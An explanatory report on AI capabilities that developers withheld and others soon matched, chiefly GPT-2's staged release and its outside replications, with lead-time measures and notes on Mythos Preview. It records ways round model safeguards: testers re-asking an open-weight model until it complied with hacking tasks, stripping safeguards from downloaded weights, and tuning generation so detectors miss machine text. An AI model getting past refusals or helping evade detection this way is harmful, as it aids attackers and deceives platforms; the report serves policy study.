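# AI capabilities held back and soon matched by others: what the delays achieved and how they were judged

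## What it means to hold back an AI capability, and how to measure a delay

To hold back, or withhold, an AI capability is to build a system, judge it risky, and keep it from the public for a time or for good. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that writes text, in 2019, and Voice Engine, a tool that copies voices, in 2024. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software, in 2026. Developers have made similar decisions about image and video generators, chatbots and face search. Each time, others later offered much the same capability, often within months.

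Observers draw opposite conclusions from that sequence. If an equivalent was coming anyway, the delay can look useless, or like advertising, but a few months' warning can also look like the most a careful developer could have provided. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that researchers split this way over GPT-2. Some thought the decision a wise precaution and others dismissed it. The Mythos decision revived the argument. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus summed up the dismissive view as "Scare, hype, release" and noted that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement had since moved to Anthropic. The security experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* agreed that the model's abilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

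Some of this disagreement comes from vague terms. "Others soon had it" can refer to a rival laboratory's private prototype or to a file that anyone can download, and the two may appear many months apart. The two camps also disagree about what a delay is supposed to achieve.

### How a capability reaches the public

AI researchers typically change something about how a model learns, compare the result with similar models and write a paper. They then put the code and the trained model online so that others can check the work, as Shevlane describes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, of which there may be billions. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. Shevlane complains that powerful software released this way has a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because everyone treats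 it mainly as a scientific result and only secondarily as a machine.

Companies have added commercial routes. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. Or it can build a finished product, such as a chatbot, that people use without writing code. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release (smaller or weaker versions first), a hosted product, an API, downloadable weights, and fully open, which includes the training data. The developer also chooses whether to give access to everyone or only to people it has vetted.

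A developer can withhold any of these while releasing the others. In 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and let customers query the model through an API, but it withheld the weights. People can still learn about a closed model by querying it. Solaiman notes that outsiders used a testing tool on that API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

Whom a developer slows down depends on what it withholds. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a highly capable group can rebuild the code from a good paper, so published code mostly helps less skilled people. Published weights mostly help people who cannot afford to train a model. The people who gain most from any publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the material but not to have produced it themselves.

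One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a typical release sequence that starts with research papers and the general architecture, followed by an API or a test site, and then the weights. That order makes sense if developers are worried about amateurs, but it does much less against a well-funded rival, which may need only the paper.

A laboratory can still use a model that it holds back from the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A delay can limit misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't address accidents inside the laboratory.

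### Three dates for one match

A match occurs when another system arrives that can do roughly what the held-back one does. The date of the match depends on who has to be able to use the new system.

The earliest date is usually when another developer first has the capability, but outsiders often can't see this. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies sell. A rival may therefore have matched a held-back system months before outsiders know.

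The next date is when the public can use an equivalent through a service with safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the rules and, if necessary, switch the service off.

The last date is usually the one on which anyone can download an equivalent model, and the developer then permanently loses most of its control. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) and run unmonitored copies. When one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied.

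GPT-3 shows how the dates used to measure a delay can differ. DeepMind built a comparable language model, Gopher, but kept it fully closed to the public. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, until May 2022 groups that wanted the weights of such a model mostly had to develop one through their own research. After Meta released OPT-175B that month, the main way to get the weights was for one group to copy the model and publish the result.

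In 2026 the wait for downloadable weights is shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May. For hacking skills, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. These figures are only a rough guide for held-back models, because they count from the day a closed model went on sale. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

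A delay can fail when judged by one of these dates and succeed when judged by another. Suppose a company withholds a hacking tool for fear of a hostile government, and that government's own laboratory builds an equivalent a month later. The delay held the government back by a month. But if nobody can download an equivalent for a year, it kept the tool from petty criminals for that year. Commey (2026) states in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding delays only those who have no other route. A state agency or a rich gang may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, or train a copy on the outputs of a hosted model, while a small hospital's IT department will probably do none of these.

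A group that can download a model may still be unable to run it, so Commey wants release records to track when each group starts using a model, as well as the dates of announcement, hosted access and weights. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model.

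A service may also fail to match a held-back capability for users whose requests its safeguards block. After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

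Dating a match also requires deciding what counts as "roughly the same". AISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 therefore has two match dates, depending on whether the feared capability is solving separate puzzles or carrying an attack through, so any claim of a match should name the task.

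### Lead time

The length of a delay is easy to state and can mislead. If a developer sits on a system for two years while the public uses a rival's version for most of that time, the two years say little about what the public was spared. Lead time is the better measure. Take the date of the developer's own release or the date of the first public match, whichever is earlier, and subtract the date on which the developer could have released:

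lead time = (earlier of own release and first public match) − (date release was possible)

If the result is negative, lead time is zero. That happens when somebody else's equivalent was already on offer before the developer was ready.

If a company could release a model on 1 January but waits until 1 October, and a competitor offers the public an equivalent on 1 June, the delay is nine months and the lead time is five. For the last four months, the company is withholding something that people can get elsewhere.

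A "public match" here means an equivalent that ordinary people can use, whether through a service or by download. A prototype in a rival's laboratory or a trial for a few chosen partners doesn't end the lead time. Suppose the competitor's June offering is a service with safeguards, the company's October release is also a service, and no equivalent can be downloaded until 1 February of the following year. The lead time is still five months, but someone whose main fear is unmonitored use could rightly point out that a downloadable equivalent took thirteen months to appear.

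The starting date is the least reliable part of the calculation, because only the developer really knows when it could have released the system, and it has an interest in how the delay is judged. The announcement date is often the best substitute, but it makes the lead time look shorter than it was if the system was ready earlier. A developer may also insist that release was "not possible" until it had built safeguards, which lets it claim there was no delay. The fairer starting point is the day the system worked well enough to release as it stood.

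### What the time is worth

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that no one can keep a fixed level of capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. She thinks a modest delay is still worth having if people use it to prepare. Much of the preparation she sketches needs no AI, such as training the operators of power grids and water systems or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also urge work on reducing the harm done after a capability has spread.

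Commey turns this into a race. Selected defenders get early access, and the head start is real only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Say defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. If the two waiting times are independent and each rate stays constant, the chance that the defenders make it is

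μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before it closes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is about 11 percent, and even an endless window would raise it only slightly, to one in nine. If the two speeds were swapped, their chance in the same one-year window would be about 88 percent, so the window's length alone is a poor predictor of success. These rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also leaves out fixes that don't work and early recipients who leak, both of which would lower the odds.

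Defenders can build little protection against some dangers. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with dangers that work through social habits, citing criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks and fix millions of machines by automatic update, but no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Defenders might use the lead time to issue warnings or change how banks confirm identity, but such changes are slow.

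Withholding a capability to gain lead time also makes legitimate users, including some defenders, wait along with criminals. Commey shows that if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives attackers a longer period of access than defenders. That alone doesn't justify release, which would also give the capability to opportunists who had no other way to get it.

### How the decision moves the match date

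A developer that holds back a capability can, by its own conduct, hasten or delay the point at which others match it.

Publicity about an AI capability brings forward the date when others match it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how other groups came to build models like GPT-3. It found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped them up most, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories seem to have lacked mainly the realisation that such models were worth building. An announcement can prompt that realisation even without any code, and a warning that a system is too dangerous to release is especially effective publicity. The finding comes from a few case studies of one kind of model. The research also found that access to computing power was the main constraint, so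 news of a breakthrough presumably speeds up only groups that can pay to follow it up.

Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, treats the announcement of a powerful model as an early sign that similar ones are close behind. His example is o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and previewed in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. The four-month gap doesn't establish how much of DeepSeek's speed came from the preview and how much from work already under way.

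Publishing the method can shorten the wait further. In the invented case, suppose others would have matched the model on 1 August if the company had kept quiet, but matched it on 1 June because the company announced the model and described how it worked. Disclosure shortened the company's lead by two months. That may have been worthwhile if the announcement made defenders start work.

When others also hold back, the date moves later. If the competitor had waited until December, the lead time would have lasted nine months instead of five, ending with the company's own release in October. Shevlane argues that staged release depends on this kind of coordination. In late 2026 the largest companies were discussing it openly. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

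The most common argument for releasing a capability at once is that somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set that argument aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, that shared expectation causes the early match. Their reasoning is persuasive where a few developers watch one another and might follow an example. It is weaker where some outsider will publish regardless, because the cautious developer is then disadvantaged by waiting and the public gets the capability anyway. To tell which situation a developer faced, we would need to know what would have happened had it released at once, and there is usually little evidence of that.

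### Four questions for each episode

The same four questions apply to every case since 2019.

1. When did someone else match the capability, and who could use the match on what terms?
2. What did anyone do with the time? Plans and promises count for less here than finished work, and a developer's account of its own good use of a delay needs outside support.
3. Who went without in the meantime? This includes researchers and small organisations as well as would-be criminals, and the rich or well connected often found another way in.
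4. How did people judge the decision afterward? Later verdicts carry a risk of outcome bias, the habit of grading a choice by how things turned out and forgetting what the people who made it could have known.

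## GPT-2: why OpenAI released it in stages and how it used the nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said in the same post that it would not release the full model. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, it could continue almost any passage a user gave it, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 8 million web pages. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, OpenAI collected links that had earned at least three points from users of the forum Reddit.

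GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. It did well on tests it had not been trained for. On the Winograd challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 percent, compared with a previous record of 63.7 percent and human scores above 92 percent. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report that on one reading test it matched or beat three of four older systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 worked examples.

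OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People were already doing all of these by hand. OpenAI worried that a machine would make them cheap, and that users could tailor the output by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen text). After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, for example, GPT-2 could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

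### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

In February, OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model and publish it. It hoped withholding would limit how many groups did so at first, and that the AI community would use the time to discuss what researchers should publish. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

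The February post gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). The four steps look more orderly in retrospect than they did to observers at the time.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, text-generating code |
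| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, updated report |

Early accounts list the same two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million parameters because OpenAI had miscounted. The November release was still incomplete, since OpenAI has not released the training data as a dataset that people can browse, as Hugging Face notes on its page for the model.

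At each stage, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with the next larger model, how much they were using the current one for beneficial purposes, and how soon others would build an equivalent. Possible replication was already a factor in May, when OpenAI judged that many groups could train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version.

### Watching the forums

OpenAI's main account of the period is a report that it published in August and updated in November. In it, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI looked for misuse. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and they consulted security experts and officials. They sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

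1. People with little skill or money, moved by ideology or curiosity.
2. People with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool.
3. "Advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as teams working for a state.

The monitors found some amateurs discussing the misuse of GPT-2 on forums, but these users showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had faded by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, OpenAI's warning prompted some of the talk about misuse that its staff then had to monitor.

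Some programmers had gone further, building and openly sharing tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. These had harmless uses, but a spammer could have adapted them. Solaiman and colleagues judged the immediate risk minimal because putting such a tool to use in a real operation takes time. Across both groups, they found no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit public plans for misuse.

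OpenAI could say very little about state-backed groups. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it lacked the specialists and resources to track what they did. This was a large gap, because these groups were the best equipped to run a disinformation campaign. Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release would mainly affect people with low or middling skills, and did not expect it to slow state-backed groups much.

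OpenAI also kept its exact monitoring method secret, reasoning that extremists would move elsewhere if they knew where it was looking. The secrecy was reasonable, but it prevented outsiders from checking how thorough the search had been.

Some misuse would never have shown up on a forum. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, built a program that wrote comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. According to Input, he used GPT-2. Weiss recounts in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that he sent 1,001 comments to a federal website, stopped when they made up more than half of all submissions, and then withdrew them. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the site blocked one of his addresses but accepted comments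 from the others. Weiss then asked 108 people, who had all passed a screening test for spotting machine-written text, to sort 26 comments into human-written and machine-written. They were right 49 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Weiss was testing the website and did no lasting harm. A lobbyist with worse motives could have done the same in secret, and OpenAI's forum monitoring would have found nothing. The absence of visible misuse is therefore modest evidence that GPT-2 was not misused, and it is strongest for amateurs who would have boasted about misusing it.

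### The four partners and what they found

OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger models before releasing them to the public. The groups were at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some received the models themselves, some received a secure way to generate text from them, and some may have received both.

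The terms took a long time to negotiate. Under the standard agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, a partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly capped.

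OpenAI published a template of the agreement for other laboratories to copy, but concluded that no single arrangement would suit everyone. It had to negotiate each agreement separately, and each new partner increased the risk of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain studied whether readers believe news stories written by GPT-2. For their first survey, they gave the model the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and chose the three most convincing. About 500 people then read either one of these or the real article. Between 58 and 72 percent found GPT-2's versions credible, compared with 83 percent for the original, according to the researchers'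 own account, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They used a version of GPT-2 that was already public, so this result did not depend on privileged access.

Kreps and McCain's October survey compared the three largest versions of GPT-2 and no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers converted these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Several readers suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

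OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public. That seems fair for unedited text. But a propagandist would pick the best stories, and the full model did somewhat better at the top of the scale, where 19 readers gave it perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the smaller version. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference in averages to become statistically significant with more readers. An earlier test with hand-picked stories had found the two versions about equal, but it used only three or four stories from each.

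People can also believe a story without changing their minds because of it. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), published a year after the full release, found that reading GPT-2's stories did little to change people's views on policy. That result makes the original fear look less pressing, at least for a single story. The paper discloses that Brundage worked at OpenAI and that the company provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

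Middlebury's terrorism researchers asked whether extremists could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on four sets of texts: the manifestos of white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works. They then had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They fed the last sentence of each answer back in as a new prompt three times and joined the results into one text. They gathered about 50 such texts per ideology.

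The outputs quickly took on the vocabulary of their sources, and a statistical method grouped them by ideology. They also contained errors. For example, the white-supremacist copy of the model produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one killer's manifesto had set out such arguments to rebut them. The Middlebury team had shown that generating extremist text was feasible, but had not yet tested whether readers would find it persuasive.

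The November report includes papers from Cornell and Middlebury but no findings from Oregon, which was designing tests for bias, or from Texas, which was studying how well detectors work on text from fine-tuned models. In its own bias tests, OpenAI found, for instance, that GPT-2 tended to portray criminals as male. It found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions.

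### Trying to detect machine-written text

If platforms could reliably spot GPT-2's writing, releasing the model would matter much less. OpenAI worked on detection throughout the delay. In May it published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and each setting it tried, including the versions it was still withholding, so outsiders could study the full model's writing months before they could run it.

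OpenAI's first detector relied on counts of words and pairs of words. Solaiman and colleagues show that its accuracy depended on how GPT-2 chose each next word. When the model could choose from its whole vocabulary, the detector was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest version and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model had to choose from the 40 likeliest words, the figures rose to 97 and 93 percent. Text from larger models was therefore harder to detect, and a forger could make detection harder by letting the model choose from more words.

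Detecting GPT-2's writing from the probability that GPT-2 itself assigned to each text was less accurate, at 83 to 85 percent. Accuracy fell to 76 percent when OpenAI fine-tuned the writing model on Amazon reviews but left the detector unchanged. The Middlebury team found a similar problem with Grover, a system for generating and detecting fake news from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which missed most of the propaganda they had generated through fine-tuning. But Grover almost never labelled human writing as machine-written, so even a few flagged posts from one network could give an investigator grounds for suspicion.

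By November OpenAI had a better detector, built on another language model called RoBERTa, which caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. That was still too low for a large platform to use alone. If a site received a million posts, 1 percent of them machine-written, and the detector was right about 95 percent of both kinds, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

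Gehrmann and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, built a tool that highlights improbable words. Solaiman and colleagues report that it raised untrained readers' accuracy in spotting generated text from 54 to 72 percent. For practical defence, they had more confidence in evidence outside the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly someone produces a long post. Platforms were already using such signals against human spammers.

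OpenAI published the November detector knowing that forgers could use it to test their own text. It also found that detectors improved when trained on a larger model's output, and it used this finding as one of its arguments for releasing the full model. After nine months, defenders had useful research material and a moderately good detector, but no reliable way to stop a careful forger.

### Why OpenAI kept to the schedule

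In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release at full size. It planned to publish the last version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider. It did not say how much misuse would be enough to do so.

OpenAI found no reason to change its mind. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code written for those purposes and no actual cases of either. It added that it could not know of every threat and that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

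By then other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review in August that he expected the field to need many precedents for handling high-stakes research. Since none existed, he said, OpenAI would have to create them.

That reason is coherent but differs from the one OpenAI gave in February, which was that withholding the model would slow misuse and allow time for discussion. Once people could download a comparable model, holding back the last version could do little to slow misuse. The remaining purpose was to practice for a future model that might be more dangerous and harder to copy.

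## How other researchers reproduced GPT-2 before its full release

At least four outside projects trained a language model of about GPT-2's full size during OpenAI's nine-month delay. Anyone could download three of these models by the end of September 2019, more than a month before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

### What a reproduction needed

Shevlane describes a trained model as roughly the product of code, data and computing power. Combining them also takes skill. OpenAI had supplied a good part of what was needed by February 2019.

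The method behind GPT-2 was public. The model is a Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and OpenAI explained in its technical paper how it had scaled up the design. The text-generating code that OpenAI published with the smallest model also defined the network's structure. Connor Leahy, a student who tried to reproduce GPT-2, told Shevlane that this was "basically 80% of what you need". He still had to write the code that read in the data and ran the training, and guess some settings that OpenAI had left out.

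OpenAI withheld its training data, but anyone could collect similar pages by following the same kind of Reddit links. Other researchers did not know how OpenAI had cleaned the text afterwards.

Computing power was the main obstacle. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPUs for a week, which cost about $43,000 at 2019 prices. TPUs are processors that Google designs for AI and rents out through its cloud service. A technology company could easily afford $43,000, but most students could not.

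Opinions differed on how much skill reproducing GPT-2 took. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Leahy's attempt was close to a test of that prediction.

### Grover and Leahy's copy

The first full-sized model, Grover, appeared in late May 2019. It was the fake-news system that Middlebury's researchers tested as a detector. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, used GPT-2's architecture at three sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. They put the cost at about $25,000 for training the largest version and $10,000 for collecting the articles. The project took about two months.

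Grover was easier to direct than GPT-2. A user could specify a headline, a news site and a date, and Grover would write an article to match. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that it also needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce something realistic. In the team's own test, paid readers rated articles for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3. Propaganda by human writers averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news were less convincing than real articles. Grover was probably at least as useful as GPT-2 for producing misleading news articles, the first misuse on OpenAI's list. It was presumably less useful than GPT-2 for other kinds of writing, since its makers had trained it only on news.

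Zellers and his colleagues built Grover to defend against such articles. They adapted it to tell machine-written articles from human ones, and it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best existing detectors. Some of that advantage came from Grover's larger size. When the detectors were limited to 355 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5 percent against the largest model's articles and a detector built on GPT-2 scored 70.1 percent. The team concluded that researchers needed access to strong generators. Zellers criticised OpenAI for denying most of them that access, telling Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it."

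Zellers nevertheless kept the largest generator off the public internet at first, because he had heard that other researchers thought such models were dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". The team published the smaller generators, the detectors at every size and the training code, which OpenAI had withheld. Researchers could get the largest generator by emailing Zellers, who searched for their names on Google before replying, a check that an impostor could have passed fairly easily. Shevlane also suggests that an attacker might have recovered the large generator from the public detector, which was an adapted version of it.

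Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had copied the largest GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him, because copying something forbidden and a little frightening seemed "much cooler" than an ordinary project.

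In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the work, mostly in April and May, and between €600 and €800 of his own money. He had never used a Transformer or a TPU before. Google lent him the computing power for the main training run, which took around a week. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000.

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, spoke to Leahy within a day of the announcement and explained how people might misuse the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the warning seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after a call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher thought publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous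 systems and that the field should by then be in the habit of giving cautious developers time. Leahy didn't want to become the famous example of someone who had broken that norm.

Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. OpenAI helped him evaluate it, and he published the results in an *Addendum*. He reported perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model 43.79. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy thought his model might be worse at generating text than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He had tested it carelessly at first, partly on text the model had already seen in training.

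The professor's prediction was half right. One person with borrowed hardware could build a model of the right size in about two months, but the settings OpenAI had left out made a large difference to its quality. Withholding them still gave little protection. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had used too little data and probably the wrong values for a few settings, and that another month and more money would have greatly improved the results. Leahy also believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He withheld the large model partly because someone else might have used it to build a better one more quickly. His code and two smaller models were already online, and the larger of these slightly exceeded the biggest version OpenAI had released by then.

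### The first equivalents that anyone could download

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a full-size model called OpenGPT-2. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that no model of that size was public.

The students wanted to give other researchers a model to build on, and to show that OpenAI's strategy rested on a weak assumption. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that delay works only if copying the model is difficult and takes specialised knowledge, but they had copied it with no experience of language modelling. They also repeat the Grover team's argument that strong generators help defenders detect machine-written text.

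They adapted Grover's public training code to match GPT-2's training task and kept most of its settings, which spared them much of the guesswork that had spoiled Leahy's copy. They also rebuilt GPT-2's dataset from Reddit links and published that too. The rebuilt dataset did not match the original exactly. For example, they discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), but a sample that OpenAI later published included documents of only 40 tokens. They had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply.

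OpenGPT-2 still came close to the original. Shevlane notes that its perplexities were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. The students published the weights, along with a web page where people could generate text without installing anything.

In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that was then the largest language model the public could download (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019). It was trained to respond to "control codes", labels that set the style or subject of the text. A user could ask for a product review with a particular star rating or, as Shevlane points out, a post in the style of Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI's decision had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use for deception,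 and CTRL reduced that difficulty. The paper shows CTRL's abilities mainly through sample texts, so it is hard to compare the quality of its writing with GPT-2's. Training took two weeks on 256 TPU cores, the same as for the largest Grover, and would have cost about $25,000 at the price the Grover team paid.

Salesforce gave more reasons for publishing than the other groups did. Keskar and colleagues appealed to scientific openness and argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had proved inadequate for governing technologies with many uses. They had imagined how people might misuse the model, and they attached a code of conduct that they admitted had "no legal force". They also asked users to email them about how they were using the model.

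Salesforce said that experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with member organisations across industry and civil society, had reviewed the release in advance. Shevlane found that the review was more limited than this suggested. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions to consider, but they didn't recommend release or consult the member organisations. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

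The Grover team released its largest generator to everyone that same month, on the grounds that similar models were already public. A senior member of OpenAI later told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to publish the full GPT-2 in November.

### Who paid for the computing

All four projects used Google's TPUs. Leahy and the Brown students trained their models for free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that gives researchers computing power. Zellers and his colleagues acknowledged credits from Google Cloud, and Salesforce's researchers thanked the head of the same Google team for help with TPUs.

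The programme helped both Leahy and the Brown students after early setbacks. Leahy had almost given up because his borrowed processors didn't have enough memory for such a large model. When Google's staff emailed to ask for feedback, he mentioned the problem, and they offered him a much larger cluster. The Brown students' first application through the website failed, but they reached the head of the programme through a contact at their university. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's team was happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because it feared news stories about Google handing out "dangerous compute".

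Leahy guessed that someone at Google found the project funny. Gokaslan gave a commercial reason, which Shevlane finds more convincing. Programmers must tailor a large model's code to particular hardware. If the first public versions of GPT-2 ran on Google's TPUs, anyone who built on them would find it easiest to keep using TPUs, and companies would have to pay to do so. For a while, training such a model was also much less work on TPUs than on the GPUs (graphics processors) sold by Google's rival Nvidia. This account comes from someone who received the computing power, and Google may have had other motives.

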